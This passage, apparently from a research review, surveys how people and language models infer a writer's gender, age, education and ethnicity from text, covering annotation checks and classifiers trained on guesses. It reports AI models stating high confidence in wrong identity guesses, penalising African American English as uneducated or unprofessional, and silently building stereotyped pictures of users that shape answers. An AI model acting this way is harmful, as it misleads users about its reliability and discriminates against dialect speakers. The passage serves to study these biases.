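Unlike the readers who labelled the PersonalReddit profiles, Flekova and colleagues' raters couldn't leave a trait blank when they weren't sure, but they did give a confidence score. Their confidence averaged 3.47 out of 5 for correct guesses about gender and 2.84 for wrong ones, so it was somewhat useful for judging accuracy. They felt surest when a writer mentioned family ("husband", "wife") or clothes, and least sure with work topics and formal words such as "negotiable".

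### Why older writers seemed younger

In the Dutch game, the average of all the guesses missed a user's age by 4.8 years, and individual players missed by 5.8. The American raters missed by 7.3 years, or 6.1 when the researchers averaged the nine guesses. Guessing the sample's average age every time would have missed by 8.6. The Dutch players probably had an easier task because so many of the users were teenagers.

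In both experiments, people underestimated the ages of older writers, and the error grew with age. In the Dutch data, the underestimates began with writers in their late twenties. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that people between about 30 and 55 write the most standard language, because that is when they feel the most pressure at work to conform. The writing of a 35-year-old may therefore be hard to distinguish from that of a 50-year-old.

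Part of the pattern would appear even if readers had no misconceptions about age. A reader who can't tell whether a tweet is by a 25-year-old or a 55-year-old may sensibly answer 40, which is 15 years too high for the younger writer and 15 years too low for the older one. The Dutch players did overestimate the youngest users. A real bias towards youth would also lower the average guess, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found a small drop. Their 200 writers had ages spread evenly from 15 to 34, averaging 24.5, and the average guess from random tweets was 23.3.

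### Exaggerated cues and false ones

Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"*, looked for words that misled people about a writer's gender. For each word, they correlated how often each writer used it with the share of raters who thought the writer was a woman, and separately with whether the writer was one. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link.) If the first correlation is much stronger than the second, raters seem to give the word more weight than it deserves. If the second is zero, the word has no value as a cue.

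They applied this to the words most likely to mislead people. To find words that made men seem like women, for instance, they looked only at male writers and picked the words associated with more guesses of "woman". The paper has largely the same team and gender ratings as the study by Flekova and colleagues, so on gender the two count as one experiment.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people's mistakes were mostly exaggerations of true differences. Here are seven of the 20 most misleading words, with positive numbers meaning a link to women:

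| Word | Correlation with raters guessing "woman" | Correlation with being a woman |
|---|---|---|
| love | 0.335 | 0.252 |
| cute | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| you | 0.193 | 0.127 |
| sports | −0.154 | −0.086 |
| war | −0.145 | −0.103 |
| Ebola | −0.081 | −0.006 |
| research | −0.055 | 0.005 |

The last two rows, "research" and "Ebola", don't fit the pattern. The paper uses "research" as an example of a correct belief that raters took too far, but its own table puts the word's link to actual gender at 0.005, which is too close to zero to count as a difference and, if anything, points towards women. "Ebola", which was in the news at the time, had no real link to gender either. Of the other 18 words, 15 were linked significantly more strongly to guessed gender than to actual gender. For the remaining three ("OMG", "David" and "news"), the difference was small enough to be chance.

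So 15 of the 20 words support the claim of exaggeration, at least on the paper's own test. But the test is too easy to pass. A word will correlate more strongly with guesses than with the truth even when readers use it perfectly. Imagine a reader who has only the word "cute" to go on and guesses "woman" whenever it appears. The word's correlation with the guesses is then 1, while its correlation with actual gender is still about 0.2. In general, for a reader who makes the best possible use of a text,

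r(word, guess) = r(word, truth) / r(guess, truth)

because everything in the guess comes from the text, whereas much of what makes people men or women leaves no trace in their tweets. From the counts that Flekova and colleagues give, the majority guess had a correlation of about 0.72 with actual gender. Even ideal raters would therefore make each word look about 1.4 times as strong as it is. Ten of the 18 words with a real link have a ratio of 1.4 or less, including "love" (1.3) and "war" (1.4). "Sports" (1.8) and "history" (1.9) do look overused, though not by a lot. "Research" and "Ebola" are the clearest mistakes, since an ideal reader would have ignored words with no link to gender.

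The same test applies to some of the cues for age. In the study by Flekova and colleagues, the averaged guesses had a correlation of 0.63 with real age, so a cue's correlation with perceived age can be up to about 1.6 times its correlation with real age before the cue counts as overused. A group of words about government and labour unions made writers seem older (0.349) and did come from older writers (0.287), so raters were not overusing it. They relied too heavily on a group of words about golf and racing, which had a correlation of 0.278 with perceived age and only 0.085 with real age. Raters also took angry writers to be slightly younger, though anger had almost no correlation with real age (−0.009).

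### Education and politics

People did worst at guessing education. Carpenter and colleagues showed raters tweets by 1,000 people, split equally among those with no college degree, a college degree, and an advanced degree such as a master's. Raters guessed correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Their accuracy was about 58.2% for writers without a degree, 55.1% for those with a college degree, and 22.9% for those with an advanced degree, which is worse than chance.

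Raters mostly underestimated writers' education. They relied too heavily on swearing, "lol" and "wanna" as signs of having no degree, and on words such as "tech" and "web" as signs of an advanced one. The paper attributes the low score for advanced degrees to raters' narrow idea of how people with those degrees write. The make-up of the sample may also have contributed, since far fewer than a third of American adults have an advanced degree. A rater who assumed the usual proportions would reasonably have chosen that answer rarely, and would have scored badly on this sample.

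The education labels used to score the raters' guesses were also weak. Carpenter and colleagues had no record of users' schooling and inferred it from the job each user mentioned, so it is unclear how many of the raters' apparent errors were errors in the labels.

Some of the trouble came from age. The researchers estimated each writer's age from the tweets with an existing program, then correlated the estimate with actual and perceived education:

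| Education | Correlation of apparent age with actual education | Correlation of apparent age with perceived education |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | −0.13 | −0.38 |
| College degree | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Advanced degree | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Raters thought that writers who sounded young had no degree, although the instructions said that everyone was over 22 and had left education. In the top and bottom rows, a gap of this size might appear even with good raters, because guesses about education were so weakly related to the truth. This is less likely to explain the middle row, where sounding older was unrelated to having a college degree but still made raters noticeably more likely to guess one.

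Politics was much easier to guess. Raters correctly identified 82% of writers as liberal or conservative, but the researchers had picked users who followed four prominent politicians on one side and none of four on the other. When tweets contained no politics, raters seem to have relied on gender instead. They mistook liberals who wrote about sports for conservatives, and conservatives who wrote "girl" or "wanna" for liberals.

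### Guessing ethnicity

None of these experiments covered ethnicity. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2021), in *Black or White but Never Neutral*, came closest. They took 100 tweets by Londoners, removed the emoji, and asked 20 Black and 20 White Londoners whether each writer was Black or White. More than 70% of both groups thought the writer was Black for 9 of the tweets and White for 23. If the readers had guessed at random, almost no tweets would have reached that level of agreement. Both groups split roughly evenly on another 13 tweets, including "Next step manager then owner. By 28 just watch me", which was by a Black writer. The readers' views of the remaining tweets were too weak or too divided to classify.

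Robertson and colleagues then added emoji to 24 of the tweets and showed them to 488 other Londoners. Readers used the emoji's skin tone as a sign of the writer's ethnicity, and it could strengthen or weaken the impression the words gave. The default yellow emoji made both groups of readers somewhat more likely to think the writer was White, and the effect was stronger among White readers.

This is good evidence that readers share expectations about how Black and White people write, but it doesn't show how often their guesses are right. The researchers used the guesses only to select tweets and did not report how accurate they were. They had also judged the writers' skin tone from profile photos, which may not match the ethnicity the writers would report.

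*Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports how accurately physicians could tell from clinical notes whether a patient was Black or White, though these texts were written about the patients, not by them. The physicians were right in 54% of 420 responses, with 70% for White patients and 37% for Black patients, so they leaned towards guessing "White". A model trained on such notes had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it gave a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen White patient 83% of the time. Without the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC was still 0.73. The notes contained a lot of information that experienced readers missed, so poor human guesses don't prove that a text reveals nothing.

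### Newer work on gender

Research since 2020 has returned to the question without repeating the large Twitter experiments. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers read 300 reviews by people whose gender was known. They chose "definitely male" for only 18. They judged 35 to be by women and were right every time. One review provides much less evidence than 20 tweets, and the volunteers seem to have recognized this.

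Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *Feels Feminine to Me*, argue that asking raters to guess whether a writer is a man or a woman, as the Twitter experiments did, wrongly treats a feminine style as the same thing as being a woman. They instead asked 130 Americans to rate the style of 510 short texts from "very feminine" to "very masculine", with ten ratings per text. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 (like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Among the ratings given with the highest confidence, it was 0.31.

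Two thirds of the texts were blog or social media posts that the researchers had cut to their first 100 characters, so raters often saw only about one sentence. Ten of the raters rated their texts again six months later and agreed only moderately with their earlier ratings (an average weighted kappa of 0.51). Women tended to rate texts as more feminine than men did, particularly when they felt confident. Raters also rated texts with many adverbs as more masculine, whereas earlier studies had found adverbs more common in women's writing. Chen, Falk and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with the writers' actual gender, so their data can't show how often texts rated masculine were written by men.

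### Training a classifier on guesses

Because guesses are cheap to collect, researchers have used them as training labels. Flekova and colleagues tested how this affects classifiers. They trained two on the same tweets by 2,607 people, one with the raters' majority guess as the label and the other with the users' stated gender. They then tested both on several thousand other people whose gender they knew.

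The classifier trained on stated gender was right 85.3% of the time, and the one trained on raters' guesses 83.4%, a small difference considering that about 14% of the guessed labels were wrong. But the raters had mistaken 16% of men for women and 12% of women for men, and the classifier trained on their guesses exaggerated this bias, misclassifying 21% of men and 13% of women. The classifier trained on stated gender misclassified about 15% of each. The classifier trained on guesses had learned the raters' systematic mistakes along with the real differences between men's and women's writing.

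Testing a classifier against people's guesses can't reveal any of this. In *Inferring Perceived Demographics from User Emotional Tone and User-Environment Emotional Contrast*, Volkova and Bachrach (2016) used annotators' impressions of about 5,000 Twitter users as labels for ethnicity, education, age, income and gender. Their gender classifier scored 0.84 on users labelled in the same way, but 0.58 and 0.66 on two collections whose gender labels came from linked blogs and from user names. They called this acceptable, at least for gender. Some of the drop must come from testing on different people, because a classifier trained on the blog-linked users scored only 0.71 when tested on users from the same collection. They had no other labelled collection to check the education and ethnicity results against.

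In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) compared classifiers trained on perceived and self-reported race. They asked US Twitter users to report their race in a survey, and kept 3,937 who were White, Black, Latino or Asian. A classifier trained on Volkova and Bachrach's perceived labels separated Black users from everyone else almost as well as one trained on the self-reports, with an AUC of 0.859 against 0.866. Its AUC was 0.022 lower on average across the four groups. But when it sorted a balanced sample into all four groups, it was right only 38.3% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the classifier trained on self-reports and 25% for random guessing.

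The difference between those two results suggests the perceived labels weren't the only problem. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks people, and the ranking was nearly as good. Only 150 of the 3,380 users with perceived labels were Latino, so a classifier trained on them would seldom predict "Latino" however accurate the labels were. The annotators had also seen the users' profiles, so their impressions of race may have come from photos and names as much as from tweets.

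A model trained on readers' guesses predicts how a writer will come across to readers. This suits a study of whether people treat writers differently for seeming Black or uneducated, since readers react to what they perceive. But the model is a poor way to estimate how many Black users or graduates a forum has, because it will tend to misclassify people whose writing doesn't match what readers expect of their group.

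## How annotators check a correlation that a model has found

Readers are poor judges of a stranger's education but good at narrower questions. For example, most people can tell whether a text contains a hedge, such as "perhaps" or "sort of". Researchers can use this skill to check a correlation that a model has found.

Suppose a tool reports that older writers use hedged phrasing more often than younger ones. To check this, researchers write a definition of hedged phrasing and give it to annotators, along with texts that were not used to find the correlation. The annotators mark each text without knowing who wrote it. The researchers measure how often the annotators agree and use the marks to recompute the gap between older and younger writers. Then they ask separately whether the claim is stereotyped or demeaning.

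### How a tool puts a feature into words

Logistic regression produces a list of weighted words, which people have to interpret. Newer tools describe the pattern in a sentence instead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one called HypotheSAEs. It turns each text into an embedding and trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each embedding with a few active units out of a long list. Each unit tends to respond to one recognisable idea, such as surprise. A regression picks out the units that best predict the trait. A language model then compares texts that activate a unit strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference.

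The sentences that HypotheSAEs produces to describe correlations are easier to interpret than words. Earlier research on speeches in the US Congress had found that "oil companies" was a phrase typical of Democrats, which doesn't show whether the speakers liked oil companies. HypotheSAEs produced the description "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

But the description may not match what the unit responds to. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter:

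S(description) ≥ S(unit) − δ

For age, the separation S is the difference between the share of older writers among texts with the feature and the share among texts without it. The penalty δ is (1 − m)/q, where m is the lower of the precision and recall with which the description identifies texts that activate the unit, and q is the share of texts without the feature, or the smaller share if the unit and the description give different ones. If a unit has a separation of 0.30, 80% of texts lack the feature and m is 0.9, then δ is 0.125 and the description must have a separation of at least 0.175. If m is 0.7, δ is 0.375, which is larger than the unit's separation, so even a fairly accurate description may fail to predict the trait.

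Descriptions of style seem particularly unreliable. In *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts, then trained a smaller model to score how well such a description fits a text. The average correlation between its scores and human judgments in 21 datasets was 0.34. It was 0.79 for sentiment in Yelp reviews but only 0.24 for African American English (a dialect that many African Americans speak), 0.17 for "The author is female", and 0.08 or less for "The author uses incorrect grammar".

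They also inspected 2,000 of the system's highest-scoring descriptions by hand. About 10% were plain errors, describing features that weren't in the text or the opposite of what it showed. Another 6% came from spurious correlations. For example, "The author uses two exclamation marks" often got a high score on texts that sounded excited but had no exclamation marks. If that feature predicted youth, a researcher might report a finding about punctuation when the system had detected excitement.

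Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, also warn that language models invent details and add their own biases when they describe style. They instead had models write 1.8 million texts from instructions that used combinations of 1,010 known style features, and trained a system to recover the instructions from the texts. This gives them a correct description of every synthetic text, but it can't show how older people write.

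### Writing the definition

"Hedged phrasing" is too vague for annotators to mark consistently. A workable definition might be "a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim", with rulings on borderline cases. "I think" counts in "I think it closes at six" but not in "I think about her every day". "May" counts in "it may rain" but not in "you may go". Researchers can try the definition on twenty or so texts, see where annotators disagree, revise it, and discard those texts.

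Annotators also need to account for text length. If older people write longer posts, more of their posts will contain at least one hedge, even if they hedge no more often per sentence. Cutting every text to the same number of words removes this problem.

Vague features are hard to check because they fit almost any text. Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, tested style descriptions for a model that judges whether two texts have the same author. For each of 40 documents, they took five features that their method linked to the text and five that it linked to very different texts. The features included "style is declarative" and "tone is friendly". Three annotators rated all ten, in shuffled order, from 1 (doesn't apply) to 3 (applies often). The linked features averaged 2.41 and scored higher than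 the unrelated ones in 72% of documents. But the unrelated features still averaged 2.10, and the annotators thought that many of them applied at least somewhere. Without the unrelated features for comparison, an average of 2.41 out of 3 would have looked like strong support.

### Marking fresh texts

Annotators have to check a correlation on new texts because a tool that searches thousands of features will find some that fit its own data by chance. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split every collection of texts in half. Their system proposed differences from one half, and people checked them on the other.

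Annotators also shouldn't know the writer's age or which group the tool linked to hedging. Zhong and colleagues give the example of raters who unconsciously associate women's activities with family. Such raters might mark more of the women's texts as mentioning family, confirming a difference that isn't there. Hiding the labels doesn't fully prevent this bias, because a post about grandchildren still reveals roughly how old its writer is. For a feature like hedging, researchers can show annotators one sentence at a time, which hides most of these clues.

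It is also better not to show annotators the model's explanation. In a second experiment, Alshomary and colleagues gave four people a document and asked them to choose which of three others was by the same author. Without explanations, pairs of annotators hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.03). When they saw the system's descriptions of the documents' style, kappa rose to 0.45. Average accuracy also rose, from 57% to 77%, but these figures cover only the cases the model got right, apparently six or seven per person in each condition. Where the model was wrong, the annotators were wrong too, with or without the explanation. People who receive the same hint will tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the hint is correct.

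### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators mark 200 texts for hedged phrasing, 100 by older writers and 100 by younger ones, with these results:

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 60 | 20 |
| Annotator A: no | 20 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 160 of the 200 texts (80%). Each says "yes" to 80 texts (40%), so by chance they would both say "yes" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both say "no" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), for a total chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58, which is moderate agreement. People can recognise hedged phrasing under this definition, though they still disagree about one text in five.

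Kappa can be low when a feature is rare, even if annotators agree on most texts. If both annotators say "yes" to 4 texts, both say "no" to 176, and each alone says "yes" to 10 of the other 20, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is only 0.23. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers. It gives 0.89 here. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for a task in which people chose which of two rewritten posts sounded more like the original writer. Most answers favoured the same system, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 and AC1 was 0.30. The paper treats AC1 as the fairer figure.

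For checking a correlation, though, the low kappa is a useful warning. In the example with the rare feature, at least one annotator said "yes" to 24 texts, but both said "yes" to only 4 of them. The high overall agreement comes almost entirely from texts without the feature, but the size of the gap depends on which texts have it.

### Recomputing the association

In the main example, annotator A found hedged phrasing in 45 of the 100 texts by older writers and 35 of the 100 by younger ones, a gap of 10 points. The standard error of the gap is

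√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) = 0.069

and 1.96 times that is about 13.5 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −4 to +24 points. The true gap could be large, or zero, or slightly in favour of younger writers, so the link between hedging and age is unproven even though people can recognise hedging.

Annotator B's marks might show no gap between older and younger writers. B also said "yes" to 80 texts, but 40 of them could be by older writers and 40 by younger ones without changing any number in the table above. Since a kappa of 0.58 allows this, researchers should compute the gap from each annotator's marks or have a third person settle the disagreements.

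The gap in the example has a p-value of about 0.15, which misses the usual 5% threshold. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true gap of this size from zero, researchers would need more texts, about 375 from each group. They would need even more if they were testing twenty features that the tool had reported, because each test would then need a stricter threshold.

Zhong and colleagues used crowd workers to check real findings. A language model had first estimated how much better each description fitted one group of texts than the other, using the texts that produced the finding. Three crowd workers then rated from 0 to 1 how certain they were that a text fitted a description, and the researchers averaged the ratings and compared the two groups.

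| Finding | Gap, model's marks | Gap, people's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants call for fair treatment more than Trump's | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Trump's refer to illegal immigrants as criminals more than Obama's | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's budget airline complain about legroom more than reviews of Air Canada | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more than men's | 0.11 | 0.08 |

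Every gap in the table is smaller when people do the marking, and three are less than half the size. Part of the drop was probably inevitable, because the system kept the findings with the most convincing gaps in its own half of the data, and some of those gaps were large by chance. The model may also have been a poor substitute for people.

Zhong and colleagues tested 21 findings, and 13 held up. They had chosen the 21 from 3,296, partly because they expected them to reach significance with fewer than 200 texts, so the success rate for the rest is probably lower. Only one of the published examples is about a writer's own traits, and it concerns gender. There doesn't seem to be a published check of this kind for age or education.

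### Checking signs of ethnicity

For ethnicity, the closest example is a check of dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be in African American English. The classifier comes from the project that supplied the race labels for Elazar and Goldberg's tweets. They ran it on C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Three native speakers of the dialect, all with a background in linguistics, then looked for its features in 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out.

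The annotators agreed well on whether the features were present (a kappa of 0.75). The classifier was least reliable at its highest probabilities. The annotators found the features in only 23.0% of the texts it scored at 90% or more, compared with 44.7% of those it scored at 50–60%. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or contained the names of rappers such as Lil Wayne. The researchers note that the classifier was fitted to tweets and may do better on them, but it has often been applied to web pages.

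Even the texts that did contain dialect features were poor evidence of ethnicity, so a feature can easily pass the agreement test and still be a bad sign of who is writing. In the version of C4 filtered for offensive words, the annotators judged 51% of these texts unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of that 51% looked machine-written, and some were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things.

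### Asking whether the claim is demeaning

A claim can be both accurate and insulting, so researchers need to ask about accuracy and offence separately. For the hedging example, they could ask people whether "older writers hedge more" matches a common stereotype (for example, that old people dither), whether they would object to a report that described them this way, and whether a more neutral wording would be as accurate. It is best to ask these questions after the annotators have finished marking hedges, since an annotator who dislikes the claim may mark fewer.

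The annotators should include members of the group concerned, partly because they may know that the description is wrong. In African American English, "he be walking to school" means that he usually walks to school. The uninflected "be" marks a habit, and linguists have shown that it follows consistent rules. An outsider, or a tool like the one that Patel and colleagues built, might describe it as incorrect grammar, which would be inaccurate and demeaning.

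But members of a group can disagree about whether a text is harmful. The three annotators who agreed well about dialect features had a kappa of −0.02, no better than chance, on whether a text was a stereotypical or harmful portrayal of the dialect or its speakers. On whether a language model should generate such a text, kappa was 0.19. Deas and colleagues attribute this to differences in personal perspective. The annotators judged 24.5% of the filtered texts to be stereotypical, but with so little agreement, three other native speakers could easily have produced a very different figure. For this question, it makes more sense to report each annotator's objections, and to treat one well-explained objection as a reason to reconsider the claim, than to take a majority vote.

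Annotators can also misjudge what is authentic to their own group. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators rated whether continuations of texts sounded like something a Black American would say, on a scale where positive scores mean agreement. Real speech from interviews with speakers of African American English averaged 0.39, while GPT's imitations averaged 1.01, so the annotators apparently found the imitations more typical than the real speech.

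### What the check can't show

If hedging passes every step, researchers have shown that people can recognise it and that older writers in this collection used it more, but not that age causes it. The older writers might have been posting about their health, a topic on which anyone would hedge. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues point out that women's more frequent mentions of family in accounts of happy moments need not mean that family matters more to women, who may mention people of all kinds more often.

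The annotators' marks also can't show whether the pattern holds in texts from other sources, because the fresh texts come from the same source as the original ones. Testing that requires a different collection, as in the experiments that swapped blogs and social media posts.

The check also doesn't show whether a particular classifier relies on hedging. A classifier might predict age from words like "pension", even if a separate tool correctly finds that older writers hedge more. To find out, researchers would have to remove the hedges from the text and see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

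### Using a language model as the annotator

Human marking is slow and expensive. Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 on checking 21 findings, whereas HypotheSAEs generated its descriptions of congressional speeches for $1.29. Movva and colleagues therefore tested their findings by having GPT-4o-mini mark the unseen texts, and 45 of 60 held up. These tests show that the descriptions are predictive when a language model applies them, but people might apply them differently.

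Some models are good at marking narrowly defined features. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave three model set-ups 100 short interview extracts and asked about five grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "she fun". They compared the answers with a linguist's marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an average F1 of 0.91 when it reasoned before answering and its prompt warned against over-marking. Without the reasoning or the warning, it scored 0.62.

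The models' typical mistake was to mark too much. With the basic prompt, recall ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 but precision only from 0.49 to 0.74. When the two set-ups without reasoning reported a missing "-s", as in "when he come down here", they were right less than a quarter of the time. About 96% of the passages that the models quoted for false positives were in the transcript, so they rarely invented evidence. Only one linguist marked the extracts, so we don't know how often two linguists would have agreed. Newer models may well do better.

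How much such mistakes matter depends on whether they fall equally on both groups. If they do,

measured gap = (h − f) × true gap

where h is the share of texts with the feature that the model marks, and f is the share of texts without it that the model marks by mistake. With h at 0.9 and f at 0.25, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.5. Unequal mistakes are worse because they can create a gap. Say both groups hedge in 40% of their texts and the model finds 90% of these, but it wrongly marks 25% of the older writers' other texts and 10% of the younger writers'. It will report hedging in 51% of the older writers' texts and 42% of the younger writers', a gap of nine points where none exists.

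In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that models' labels shift with signs of the writer's or subject's identity. Between January and March 2026, he tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and collected more than four million answers. In one experiment, he inserted names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. In the other, he wrote 35 short texts, each with the same content in standard American English and African American English, and asked similar questions.

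| Question | Average change in "yes" answers when the text was in African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

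The names had much smaller effects. "Yes" answers to whether a person was self-disciplined fell by 6 points for Black names, and answers to whether they were intelligent rose by 4 points for Asian names. Only 116 of 2,964 tests were significant, though the effects often had the same direction in 17 or 18 of the models. On hiring, the names had the opposite effect to the dialect, and all 19 models favoured people with Arab or Black names over people with White ones. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the form of discrimination that auditors most often test for. A researcher who swapped only names might therefore conclude that a model is unbiased when it penalises dialect heavily.

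Törnberg constructed the texts for the dialect experiment himself, and they may have more dialect features per sentence than real speech. He also had no human annotators for comparison, so the audit can't show that models are worse than people, who have prejudices about dialect too. But a drop of 69 points is very large, and other research has found similar results. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), which used 15 pairs of sentences, models inferred limited formal education from the African American English versions.

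Törnberg warns that the usual safeguard, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human ones, is unlikely to reveal these biases. This is true for names, because with 100 texts per group, as in the hedging example, the margin of error is about 14 points, far too wide to detect a 6-point shift. A 69-point shift should be easy to see, but only if the sample contains enough texts in the dialect. If 10 of 200 texts are in African American English and the model wrongly labels 7 of them uneducated, its overall agreement with the human annotators falls by only 3.5 points.

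Researchers can catch a spurious correlation by having people label enough texts from each group and comparing the model's errors across groups. They can also repeat Törnberg's test on their own feature by changing the name or dialect in a text and checking whether the model's label changes. A model that passes both tests could probably do most of the labeling for hedging, because annotators can point to the words that show it. There are no such words for "sounds educated", and in Törnberg's data that label depended mostly on dialect.

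## When a language model takes style for identity

Judgments that a text "sounds educated" are based on its overall style, and so are guesses at the writer's age when nothing in the text reveals it. Language models often make such guesses with great confidence and get them wrong. They also make them unprompted in ordinary conversations, which can change the answers people get.

### Three exam answers and six models

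Lee's experiment also included an answer by a 28-year-old woman, alongside the 17-year-old's formal exam answer and the 45-year-old's wish for hockey tickets. She wrote that happiness comes from within and listed a roof over her head, a full belly and a car. In July 2026, Lee showed six models all three answers and asked them to match each one to a label (male 17, female 28 or male 45), using each label once, and to state their confidence. Random matching would get a third of the labels right on average.

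| Model | Labels right | Average stated confidence | Teenager's answer matched to an adult | Teenager's age right without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

The three lowest-scoring models did about as well as random matching, but their mistakes weren't random. GPT-4o got all three labels wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected by chance. All three models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman.

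For the last column, the models estimated the age without labels to choose from. An estimate counted as right if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Claude Fable 5's 94% covers all three answers, but it was right in 33 of 36 trials on the teenager's answer alone, so the fall to 26% is real. Lee concludes that matching partly tests whether a model can rule out the other two labels. An estimate of 21 would also have counted as a miss, though that isn't a terrible guess for someone taking a college exam.

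Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final lowered its accuracy from 94% to 69%. This is odd, because an exam gives a teenager a reason to write formally. Lee suggests that the model treated a description of the setting as information about the people, but didn't test this. Adding a sentence to remind the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but had no detectable effect on the three lowest-scoring models.

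Lee's study has only three texts on one topic, and the teenager's answer does not fit the usual link between formality and age, so a model that relies on that link may well do better on ordinary text. The 90% is how often DeepSeek V4 misread that one answer, not an estimate of how many teenagers it would misread. Lee did not test human readers, who might have done badly too. The signed originals have been lost, so nobody can check the ages against them.

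### Confidence that doesn't help

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the guesses it makes at 80% confidence are right. DeepSeek V4 was very badly calibrated. If we treat its confidence as a constant 88%, its Brier score for being right about a label is about 0.60 (0.77 × 0.88² + 0.23 × 0.12²). Stating 33% confidence for the same guesses would have improved the score to 0.19.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated on average by comparison, with 64% confidence and 63% accuracy. But over all the matching trials, its confidence had no correlation with whether a particular guess was right (−0.015), so it was useless for deciding which guesses to trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were somewhat more confident when they were wrong, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.27. A company that used one of these three and sent only the low-confidence guesses to a human would be accepting the worse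 ones. Only Claude Fable 5 had a positive correlation, a weak 0.12, and it was underconfident overall.

With so few texts, these correlations mostly reflect which of the three answers each model was most confident in, and other texts could reverse them. Rescaling probabilities improved GPT-3.5's Brier scores on dating profiles. Here it would fix the averages but couldn't separate good guesses from bad ones.

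The best response may be to decline. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from two years earlier, never declined.

### The unspoken picture of the user

Lee asked for guesses, but a chatbot may make one about its user without being asked, for example while recommending a restaurant. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a model makes about its user during a conversation. Researchers look for a user model by training probes on the language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

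Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained their probes on introductions in which a simulated user either stated an age, gender, race or social class or only said hello. After each introduction, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and recorded the model's activations. The probes learned to predict the user's group from these activations, with "no information" as one of the possible answers.

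They then ran the probes on simulated conversations in which the user never mentioned race, gender or age, but asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned neutral items, such as bread, while others mentioned items that matched a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. By the end, the probe on Llama 3.1 predicted "Asian" in 24.6% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian items and in none of the neutral ones. On Google's Gemma 2, the figures were 98.8% and 7.4%.

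The models' direct answers hardly changed. When asked "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. Stereotypes showed up more in answers to indirect questions. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian items, when the user asked for a story about themselves at a festival "from my culture", Llama included Korean street food and K-pop. Stating one's identity helped, but not always. Even when users had given their gender at the start, stereotyped topics led the probe on Llama to predict the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

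### Whether the probes can be trusted

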